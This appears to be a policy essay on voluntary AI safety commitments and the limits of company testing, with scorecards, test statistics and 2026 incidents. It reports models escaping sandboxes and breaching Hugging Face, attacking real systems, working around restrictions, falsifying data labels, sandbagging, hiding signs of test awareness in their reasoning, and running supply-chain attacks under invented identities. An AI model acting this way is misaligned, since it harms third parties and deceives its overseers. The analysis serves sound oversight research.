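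In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for successful attempts at a task. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes these decisions to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking.

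The second reason matters for the case for voluntary frameworks. OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards during the development of a "Critical" model, and the company tightened its controls when it thought it might have one. Security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and the new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as what it monitored. Few companies would accept such expense just for appearances. Under the new procedure, as Fortune (2026) describes it, the system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff must pause the run if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes.

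But the framework had not prevented the gap. Before the incident, OpenAI had not monitored every training run in which a model could use software tools.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent meant to search a stored copy of the web found a way onto the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use of tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that the pause ended on 1 October. The White House was not threatening to step in, and Trump told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). But lawmakers were demanding a slowdown, and OpenAI's agents had just behaved in unexpected ways on federal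 agencies' websites. A company in that position may pause partly to avoid a law.

Two days after announcing the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

On the same day, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. This is the clearest case of a test stopping a product, and no rival had to hold back a model at the same time. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay seems to have lasted weeks.

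The Chinese developer Moonshot accepted a less capable product instead of a delay. The Next Web reported in October that the company had removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. It published the weights in November, after which it could not withdraw the model. Its choice shows that voluntary restraint also occurs outside the United States, and that it can leave much of the danger in place.

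On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. They say they told the US government first, and their statement names no algorithms and withholds the methods. This was responsible, but it also suited their incentives, because both companies rely on the same cryptography and lose no customers by keeping an attack secret. Their restraint is weaker evidence of what a company would do if silence meant giving up a profitable product.

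Most of these decisions followed an incident or near miss involving a model. This fits companies' incentives, since an incident raises a company's estimate of the danger and makes lawsuits and angry customers more likely. Companies therefore tend to show restraint late, whereas a required assessment is meant to find the problem before anyone is harmed.

The pauses were also fairly modest. Anthropic's six-week training delay was the longest with a stated length, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted of the two companies in August that "neither is stopping". Outsiders know about most of these pauses because the companies announced them or a journalist found out. A company that saw an alarming result and released the model anyway would have no reason to mention it, so a list of publicised pauses cannot show how often companies pause when they should.

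### Companies that use AI

Most companies that use AI did not train it. When a bank's chatbot gives a bad answer, the harm falls largely on the bank's own customers, which suggests that such companies should need less outside pressure to test.

Many firms that use generative AI check little of what it produces. In a global survey from July 2024, reported in McKinsey's *The State of AI* (2025), 27% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said that employees reviewed all of its output before use. A similar share said that employees checked a fifth of it or less. Reviewing outputs is different from testing a system before launch, and a company might sensibly check every legal letter but few internal summaries. Still, the answers show that practices vary widely among organisations under broadly similar commercial pressure.

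Surveys that ask whether a company follows a risk framework are hard to interpret. NIST published a voluntary AI risk framework in January 2023, but it does not certify companies that follow it. One company might say it follows the framework because it tests every system against it, and another because a manager once held a workshop. Surveys would be more useful if they asked when the company last ran a test, who ran it and whether the company changed anything as a result.

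### Did the missing law make any difference?

Safety frameworks multiplied and developers spent more on safeguards after the United States dropped its reporting duty. This does not show that the duty was unnecessary, because any of several other changes in the same period could have led companies to test more. New legal duties took effect in Europe and California. Families sued chatbot companies over deaths. Models broke into systems they were not supposed to enter, and federal agencies, which are also customers, wanted to know what had happened.

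OpenAI's documents show how hard it is to tell whether a company tests because of the law or for other reasons. In May 2026, it published a framework explaining how it complies with Californian and European law, and kept its voluntary framework. OpenAI says the voluntary framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires, but the company may have adopted them because it expected stricter laws. Most of the tests serve both frameworks, and outsiders cannot tell which ones the company would drop if the laws were repealed.

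Companies also influence legislatures, as when California wrote an existing practice into law with SB 53. A researcher who found that companies under SB 53 had better frameworks than others would have to ask whether the law improved those frameworks or whether legislators had described what the best companies were already doing.

Anthropic's explanation for rewriting its voluntary policy is perhaps the most direct evidence that the absence of law matters. The company says it could no longer make such strong commitments alone, partly because governments had not acted. By this account, weak regulation led the company to weaken its policy rather than fill the gap. But the explanation is convenient for a company that has just dropped an unpopular promise, and Anthropic also gives other reasons.

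A proper test would compare two groups of companies before and after the repeal: those that had to report to the Commerce Department, and companies as similar as possible but just below the computing threshold. Suppose the reporting companies went from ten serious tests per release to twelve, an increase of two, while the others went from six to ten, an increase of four. If nothing else affected the groups differently, the repeal would have led the reporting companies to run two fewer tests per release than they otherwise would have, even though their testing increased.

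Outsiders cannot make that comparison properly from public records, because the reports that companies filed in 2024 are confidential. METR's comparison is the closest public substitute, but it counts what companies wrote in their frameworks, not the tests they ran. Even with the confidential reports, a researcher would have at most about 15 reporting companies to study. The largest were the most exposed to European law, so the two groups would have diverged even without the repeal. All of them could also anticipate the repeal after the November 2024 election. Because the duty only required companies to report, the result would be weak evidence about what happens when a government removes a duty to test.

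California's law offers a slightly better opportunity. Its main duties start at a revenue threshold, so a researcher could compare companies just above the threshold with those just below it, if there are enough of them. That would measure the effect of imposing a duty, which may differ from the effect of removing one. A company that has hired a testing team and scheduled its releases around the team's work may keep the team and the schedule after the law no longer applies, at least until it needs to save money.

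## Whether firms keep their safety promises

Sixteen AI companies made the same eight promises to the White House in 2023 and 2024. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023, eight more companies followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. These were the first major commitments that leading AI companies made to a government, so they offer the longest record for judging how a pledge like the Accord might turn out. The companies promised to:

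1. attack their own models with internal and external red teams
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments
3. protect the weights of unreleased models
4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. mark audio and images that their systems generate
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how they did in safety tests
7. do research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy
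8. apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer

The companies said they would follow these commitments until regulations covering the same issues took effect. President Trump's revocation of the 2023 AI order did not cancel the commitments, but the White House had never set up a way to monitor them.

### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence of what the companies had done by the end of 2024. The researchers used the wording of the eight commitments to write 30 yes-or-no indicators, then searched each company's published documents. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

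The average score was 53%. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, met four, or 13%. Each yes-or-no indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so OpenAI met only one more than Anthropic.

Companies did best on promises that suited their business. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red teams had covered every danger on the White House's list, and only those two had a standing arrangement to share non-public information with the government. Companies scored an average of 34% on rewarding people who report flaws, even though a company that wants outsiders to find flaws would benefit from advertising the reward.

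Companies scored worst on security of model weights. The researchers gave a company one point if it described controls designed specifically to protect weights; general cybersecurity did not count. They gave another for a programme to detect insider threats, such as an employee planning to copy the weights, and a third for giving access only to staff whose jobs require it.

| Company | Controls for weights | Insider-threat programme | Restricted access | Score |
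|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 33% |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 33% |
| Palantir | By default | By default | By default | 100% |
| Ten other companies | No | No | No | 0% |

Anthropic lost its third point because of its policy's wording, which discussed tools for managing access but did not specify that they restricted access to the weights. OpenAI earned the same point by describing an internal service that controls access to sensitive resources, including weights.

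Sixteen companies were scored on securing model weights. The five developers with any evidence earned eight of the 48 possible points and the other eleven companies earned none, which gives the 17% average in the study's abstract. The body of the study gives 22.9% because it awards Palantir all three points on the grounds that it does not develop frontier models. The lower figure seems the better guide, since Palantir's points are not evidence that it protects weights. Default points also inflate the average score for marking audio and images, which was 92%, because half the companies had no models that produced either. In all, Palantir got seven of its 14 points by default.

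### What a zero means

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, so the company may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was to publish anything. A company might protect its weights very well but not describe its defences because the description would help a thief. Still, each of the three indicators was met by at least one developer, so some disclosure seems compatible with good security. Meta's zero is odd because the commitment covers only proprietary and unreleased weights, and Meta had released its flagship model's weights for anyone to download.

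A point is also weak evidence that a company kept its promise. Anthropic earned its point for insider threats because a policy mentioned a programme, and no outsider had to confirm that the programme worked. The researchers also gave credit for good steps that a company's other conduct undermined. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The 53% average therefore measures how well companies documented their efforts more than how many promises they kept.

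If a company promised to report publicly on its safety testing and nobody can find the report, it has probably not kept its promise. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had published safety evaluations that met the study's criteria, which required tests for severe risks such as help with biological weapons. The other eleven may have an excuse, because the commitments did not cover every model. The text that companies signed in July 2023 covered only models more powerful than the best then available, and the September version covered only models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Microsoft's score was based on a small model called Phi-4, and the company could argue that its promise did not cover that model.

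Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future commitments:

- **Be precise.** Each commitment should state its goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it.
- **Fit the company.** A business that mostly uses other companies' models should not make the same promises as one that trains its own.
- **Allow public checks.** Signatories could, for example, publish a report six months after signing that lists what they did about each promise, and ideally what they would not have done otherwise.

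The Accord follows little of this advice. It asks the same of Nvidia, mainly a chipmaker, as of OpenAI, and does not require its auditors' findings to be published. The G7 has gone further, with a voluntary scheme through which AI developers report how they manage risks. Tabassi, Tanner and Wirtschafter (2026) found that the scheme's flexible format attracted a wide range of organisations but made their reports hard to compare. A reporting requirement therefore needs a common format as well as a deadline.

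### Do pledges make companies more careful?

Companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, averaged 74% in the White House study, and the others averaged 41%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. These differences alone do not show that joining the forum or signing early makes a company more careful.

These two patterns overlap almost completely because the seven July signatories were the Forum's six members plus Inflection. Inflection scored 37%, below the average for the September signatories. This is evidence against the idea that signing early raised scores, but it is weak because Microsoft had hired away most of Inflection's staff in March 2024.

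Companies also earned points for belonging to the Forum, because membership met two indicators, one on sharing information with other companies and one on belonging to a body that shares information about risks. Without those two indicators, the gap between members and non-members shrinks from about 34 percentage points to about 30.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from which companies join the Forum. Its members develop frontier models, so they have more dangers to test for and more staff to write up the results. Size alone does not explain the gap, because Apple scored 13% and Nvidia 50%, though both are among the world's most valuable companies. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories' business practices already fit the commitments better.

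Measuring the effect of signing the pledge requires knowing what the companies did beforehand, but nobody scored them before July 2023. The study's automated search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, so companies may have earned some points for work that predates the pledge. For example, OpenAI described red-teaming of GPT-4 by outside experts in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House it would use outside red teams.

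The scores are consistent with careful companies signing first and the pledge changing little. They could also reflect a modest effect of the pledge, perhaps because a written promise helps safety staff persuade managers. But they give little reason to expect that signing would make a careless company careful.

### Tracking the Seoul commitments

The promise companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 is easier to check because it involved a public document and a deadline. According to the law firm Freshfields, signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks detailing the risk thresholds they would not cross before the next summit, in France in early 2025. A company that had not published a framework by then had broken its promise.

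All three Chinese signatories were among the eight that still had no such framework in late 2025, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out. The other five came from elsewhere, so nationality does not explain the failures very well. xAI did publish a framework, but METR listed its first version as only a draft.

It is much harder to tell whether companies do what their frameworks promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn partly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers say may be natural in such a young field. More damagingly, they found that the commitments are often too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept them.

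*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests translating each commitment into specific controls before an outsider reviews it. Suppose a firm has promised "strong protection" for its model weights. The firm and the reviewer could disagree about what that phrase requires. If the firm turns the promise into a rule that two employees must approve every copy of the weights, the reviewer can compare the approvals with the copies. The drawback is that the firm, or a contractor it hires, would usually write the controls and could choose ones that are easy to meet.

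### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on a wider range of practices. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, from A to F, and the institute averaged their grades. Comparing the results with the Seoul commitments shows how little a signature reveals:

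| Company | Grade | Score out of 4.3 | Signed the Seoul commitments | Had published a framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D- | 0.88 | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No | No |
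| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Yes | No |

Alibaba never signed but scored higher than two companies that did, xAI and Mistral. Z.ai's and Mistral's frameworks were almost sixteen months overdue when the institute stopped collecting evidence.

The grades call for some caution. The experts could weight the indicators in each area as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. A company could also keep every promise it had made and still lose marks for not answering the institute's own survey and not endorsing a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The institute acknowledges in the report that it cannot verify companies' claims or assess how well they protect their model weights, so outsiders still cannot check whether companies keep their promise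 to protect those weights, which had the worst score of the White House promises in 2024.

Outsiders cannot see some of the activity that firms promise, even when it happens. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the Forum members that agreed in 2025 to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Forum reported in February 2026 that members had done so but did not specify which companies had shared what.

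The Index's most important finding about promises is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Axios took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable alternative. But the evidence stops in early June. Over the following months, OpenAI repeatedly halted training and Anthropic reported a delay of its own, so two companies that had weakened their pledges did stop, at least for a few weeks. Written promises seem to be a poor guide to what a company will or won't do, which is a problem for anyone who has to rely on them.

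### Late and missing safety reports

In 2025 three leading developers released important models before publishing a safety report, or without publishing one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and about three weeks later published its model card, a document describing the model's abilities, limits and test results. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, arguing that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August.

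All three have since published fuller results. *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of nine AI providers, found that seven publish numerical safety results and six compare each version with earlier ones. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives safety scores by category for several variants. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro shows how safety results and the refusal rate changed from Gemini 3 Pro. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 covers attempts at malicious use in several languages and corrects an error in an earlier report. But xAI's reporting still has large gaps. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no data on whether its models could speed up AI research, and this year the company did not answer the institute's survey.

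Voluntary promises do not explain all of this reporting, because California's SB 53 now requires some of it. The legislature's stated reason was that voluntary reporting by some developers was not "consistent and sufficient", as reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a collection of legal rules and cases. The companies that were late in 2025 now risk a fine if they skip a required summary.

Companies outside the leading group report less. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found that more than 90% covered technical matters, while safety-critical subjects often appeared in fewer than half. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that the safety content of cards for models anyone can download depended more on the developer than on the model's popularity. A widely used model can therefore come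 with very little safety information.

A safety report published promptly can also go out of date without anyone noticing. Customers usually reach a model through a name in their software, and the developer can change which model that name refers to. According to *Silent Updates*, one DeepSeek name referred to a succession of systems over nineteen months. A hospital that read the safety report before signing a contract might be using a different model by the following year.

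### Promises that companies rewrite

METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's safety policy between September 2023 and the summer of 2026. A company that changes its policy this often can truthfully report that it follows the current version even if it is not doing what it originally promised.

Suppose a firm makes ten safety promises in January. By December it has kept six, broken one and deleted three from its policy. It has kept six of the seven promises in its current policy (86%), but six of the ten it made publicly in January (60%). The fairest method is probably to report the three deleted promises separately as withdrawn. The firm did not secretly break them, but anyone who relied on them has lost the protection they offered.

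The timing of a change also matters. If Larch discovers in March that its test for biological risk is badly designed and replaces it before testing its next model, it is acting sensibly. If it runs the test in May, gets an alarming result, raises the threshold in June and launches in July, it has broken its promise, even if the July policy allows the launch. Outsiders can tell these cases apart only if they know when Larch got the result, and voluntary frameworks seldom require companies to disclose that.

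It also matters who received the promise. A developer can reasonably claim a right to revise its own policy. At Seoul, however, companies promised governments "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. That promise makes no exception for cases where a competitor takes less care. Anthropic's current policy, under which it would only "strongly consider" pausing if a close competitor had weak safeguards, is hard to reconcile with that commitment, as is OpenAI's clause about rivals with weaker safeguards. Neither company has publicly invoked its exception, so neither has been shown to have broken the Seoul promise, but both companies' policies allow them to do something close to breaking it.

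A legal duty does not fully solve this problem, because SB 53 also lets developers revise the frameworks they must follow. But a large developer that makes a material change must publish the revised framework and its justification within 30 days, so the public can see which promises it has withdrawn.

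## Whether companies' own tests find the dangers

A company can keep all its promises about testing and still release a dangerous model. Suppose Larch, the imagined developer, wants to know whether its new model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus. It gives the model 400 multiple-choice questions in virology, and the model does badly. That may be the wrong test, because a novice in a laboratory mostly needs help working out why the last attempt failed, and a model that does badly in exams can still be good at that. Larch may also have tested too few cases, such as by asking every question in English. The managers who read the results may own shares that will rise if the launch goes ahead. Even if the test works and the report is accurate and alarming, the people with the power to delay the launch may not read past the first page.

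All of this can happen even if everyone at Larch is honest. The failures also need different remedies. Independent review of the results can't make up for a bad test, and improving the test doesn't help if nobody acts on what it finds.

### Tests that measure the wrong thing

A test of a dangerous ability should find the most that a model can do, which depends partly on how long the tester lets it try. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models, usually has to cap the computing power a model can use on each attempt. In 2026 AISI reported that raising such caps changed how capable models appeared to be, and even how fast the best ones appeared to be improving. A developer that stops each attempt after $20 of computing could therefore miss a dangerous ability that a criminal gang could find by spending more.

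Scores can also be too high. In July 2026 AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. For example, a model that is supposed to break into a server could pass by finding the answer in a file that the testers forgot to remove, without showing that it can break in. Even without cheating, a pass may exaggerate the danger. AISI runs many of its tests on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges, and it acknowledges that these have lacked the active defenders and defensive software of a well-protected real network.

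Testing errors can therefore make a model seem more or less dangerous than it is. A company that wants to launch the model has more reason to look for errors that overstate the danger.

### What 300 clean runs can prove

Suppose Larch has found the right test for a simpler danger, that its model might delete a customer's files without permission. Larch runs the model 300 times on realistic office tasks, and the model never does it.

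If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent runs is (1 − *p*)^300. When *p* is 1%, that chance is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Larch can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%, but the test cannot distinguish a rate of 0.5% from zero. If customers use the model a million times, a 1% failure rate means they lose their files in about 10,000 of those uses.

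Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. To be that confident that the model fails no more than once in a million uses, Larch would need about three million clean runs.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) of a simulated research task. A test of 300 runs would have missed a behaviour that rare about 60% of the time. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, so almost any test would have caught it. Astra is clearly better on this task, but its remaining failures are much harder to find. A company that keeps its tests the same size while its models improve will get more clean results, and some of them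 will be misleading.

The arithmetic also holds only if the runs are independent. If Larch used ten filing systems and ran the model thirty times on each, it learned a lot about those ten but little about the thousands its customers use.

Small tests are much better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish in three of ten attempts. The model's true success rate could have been anywhere between about 7% and 65%. Three successes were still enough to show that it could complete the attack, whereas ten failures would have been only weak evidence that it couldn't.

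### Models that recognise a test

All of this holds only if a model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. If Larch's model leaves files alone when a task looks like a test but is careless otherwise, even a million clean test runs may not show that it is safe in ordinary use.

Models have become good at recognizing when they are being tested. In April 2026 AISI described placing an open-source agent, a model that can use software tools, in a sealed test environment. AISI had tried to hide its identity, but the agent identified both the institute and one of the human operators. Apollo looked for signs of this recognition in models' written reasoning. Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41% of samples, compared with 28% for the earlier GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure rose to 51%.

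Suppose Larch's model recognises half of the 300 runs as tests and behaves well in those because it is being watched. Only the other 150 runs are then evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the lowest failure rate that Larch can rule out rises from 1% to 2%. The real position is probably worse, because the runs that a model recognises are likely to be the most dramatic ones, with an unguarded password or a tempting shortcut, which Larch most wanted to know about.

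Written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable way to tell whether a model has recognised a test. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following rules about how to write their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. With reasoning of moderate length, Astra managed this 61% of the time, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can control its written reasoning could recognise a test without mentioning it, although OpenAI saw models exercise this control mainly when asked to. When told to, Astra could also underperform on purpose (known as sandbagging) without being caught by software designed to detect it. AISI was already comparing ten methods of detecting sandbagging by December 2025.

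Some of OpenAI's evidence points the other way. The company replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's work and counted how often each model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to. Astra did so 53% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also showed awareness of being tested more often, in 9.6% of runs against 2.8%. The awareness that the models expressed does not explain the improvement, because Astra's advantage was still about 57% when OpenAI set aside every task where either model had shown it. However, OpenAI cannot rule out that the models recognised tests without saying so.

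It can be just as dangerous for a model to mistake a real setting for a simulation. Several Claude models attacked real computer systems during tests in which the instructions said there was no internet connection. When Anthropic later edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. Mistaking the setting for a simulation therefore cannot fully explain the model's behavior.

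Apollo had three days to test Astra. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because the time was so short and Astra showed so much awareness of being tested. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting a conclusion that few companies would advertise.

### What internal checks missed in 2026

The UN's scientific panel on AI warned in a preliminary report released on 1 July that safeguards could not keep pace with the technology's growing capabilities (UN, 2026). Later that month, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

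When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it knew that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but not which model was behind it. OpenAI then said on 21 July that its own models were responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The models had escaped their sandbox, a sealed environment for running software safely, and compromised part of Hugging Face's live systems. They had carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

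Five weeks later OpenAI published a technical report on what had gone wrong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) explains that the company had missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. Safety tests are supposed to produce such signs. In October METR reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and the company has since expanded that monitoring.

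On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed a similar problem. Some of its most powerful models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests before release. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic then searched transcripts from much further back. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that four models had reached the open internet in tests built by the same partner. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, had attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The tests were meant to measure hacking ability, which the models had, but the company's checks missed that the targets were real.

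Anthropic has since built software that blocks attempts to escape a test environment as they happen and alerts a person (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*). But nobody can block an action they did not think to look for, and the next case had little to do with hacking.

On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of those pages was the police department's. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police called the 81-day delay unacceptable.

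Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which covers this and other cases where Claude acted on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, the model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, which seems fair, since the false tip had gone into a spam folder or something like it. The company also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

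The delay is more worrying than the tip. Frontier developers concentrate their tests on biological weapons, hacking and AI that improves itself, and by those measures Haiku 4.5 was unlikely to cause trouble. But filling in a web form required no dangerous ability, only a badly designed task and a lack of supervision.

### Outside testers and OpenAI's own ratings

OpenAI gave its Astra models a higher risk rating for hacking than any earlier model, and outside tests have mostly supported that rating. Under the company's framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and when it released the model on 3 September it said Astra had reached that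 level.

The first outside results were mixed. The security firm Irregular tested Astra against real software and hardware, and reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 39% of the firm's hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite. Someone who had seen only that result could reasonably have thought OpenAI's rating too severe.

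AISI's results, published on 1 December, seemed to support OpenAI's Critical rating. The institute and a security firm had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that followed many best practices for defence. Testers usually plant a weakness for the model to find, but AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network with no intentional way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer model, took it over in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI itself saw the results as support for the rating. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to last much longer.

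The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that ordinary users face, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve runs suggest a success rate of at least 78% under those conditions, at 95% confidence, but they don't show how often it would succeed against an alert defender. Spending caps also affect results. The median run cost $168, so a tester who stopped every run at $150 would have recorded at least half of those successes as failures.

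OpenAI had therefore assigned the severe rating three months before the strongest outside evidence for it was published. This counts against the idea that companies always interpret their own results favorably, because the rating required OpenAI to pay for expensive safeguards. However, a reputation for building the most powerful model may have partly compensated for the expense.

OpenAI's claim that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor fared less well. Most of the tests in its own system card support the claim, but AISI's result went the other way:

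| Behaviour tested | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a planted target outside the task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Trying to get round an automatic refusal | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Serious misbehaviour in replayed staff tasks | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Falsifying data labels | Apollo | 36% | 0.17% |
| Attacking simulated outside software projects | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

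OpenAI's planted-target test and AISI's test both gave the model a very hard hacking problem and checked whether it would attack something it had no permission to touch. OpenAI wrote its test after the Hugging Face breach and placed the forbidden target close to the assigned one. In AISI's version, the model appeared to have internet access by accident and could attack software projects run by strangers. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Astra wrote malicious code for such projects and invented people to submit it. A developer that tested only for the kind of incident it had just suffered would have missed this behavior.

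AISI's figure of 29.2% also needs caution. Other AI models played the outside world, and Astra sometimes noticed, so it may have attacked because it thought nobody real could be hurt. Small changes to the instructions also made a large difference. In the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, Astra attacked in 26 of 50 runs, but in only 4 of 49 after AISI said more plainly that anything not listed was off limits. OpenAI's card gives another set of AISI results, in which Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. The difference between the two percentages probably comes from the mix of scenarios, so neither is a good estimate of how often Astra would attack in ordinary use. The direction of the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative than either figure.

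The card also shows how a company's stake in test results can affect its judgment of them, even when it hides nothing. OpenAI printed AISI's finding before AISI published its own report, but left it out of the seven points about the launch that it considers most important, which open the card. In those points, OpenAI reports that Astra is better aligned but also admits that its reasoning has become harder to monitor. Six days after publication, OpenAI revised the card to say more about the limits of its alignment tests, including that an absence of failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. An outsider with no stake in the launch might have put AISI's finding and that warning on the first page.

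### What a legal duty would fix

A law could help most with warnings that nobody acts on. It could require a named executive to answer each serious finding in writing, and let a regulator hold back the model until that happened. Timing would matter, though. The Hugging Face breach happened during testing, so an assessment required just before release would have come too late. Amodei proposes requiring an assessment when work on a new model begins, which might have been early enough if someone had kept checking as the model grew more capable. A reporting deadline would not have helped much in Philadelphia if it was counted only from when Anthropic discovered the tip.

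A legal duty could also reduce the influence of people with a stake in the result, by giving someone else the right to test the model and publish what they find. AISI already tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and publishes findings, but it has described this work as voluntary. The comparison of Sol with Astra exists because OpenAI agreed to it. A developer that expects an embarrassing result can refuse, and the public will then see only the developer's own results.

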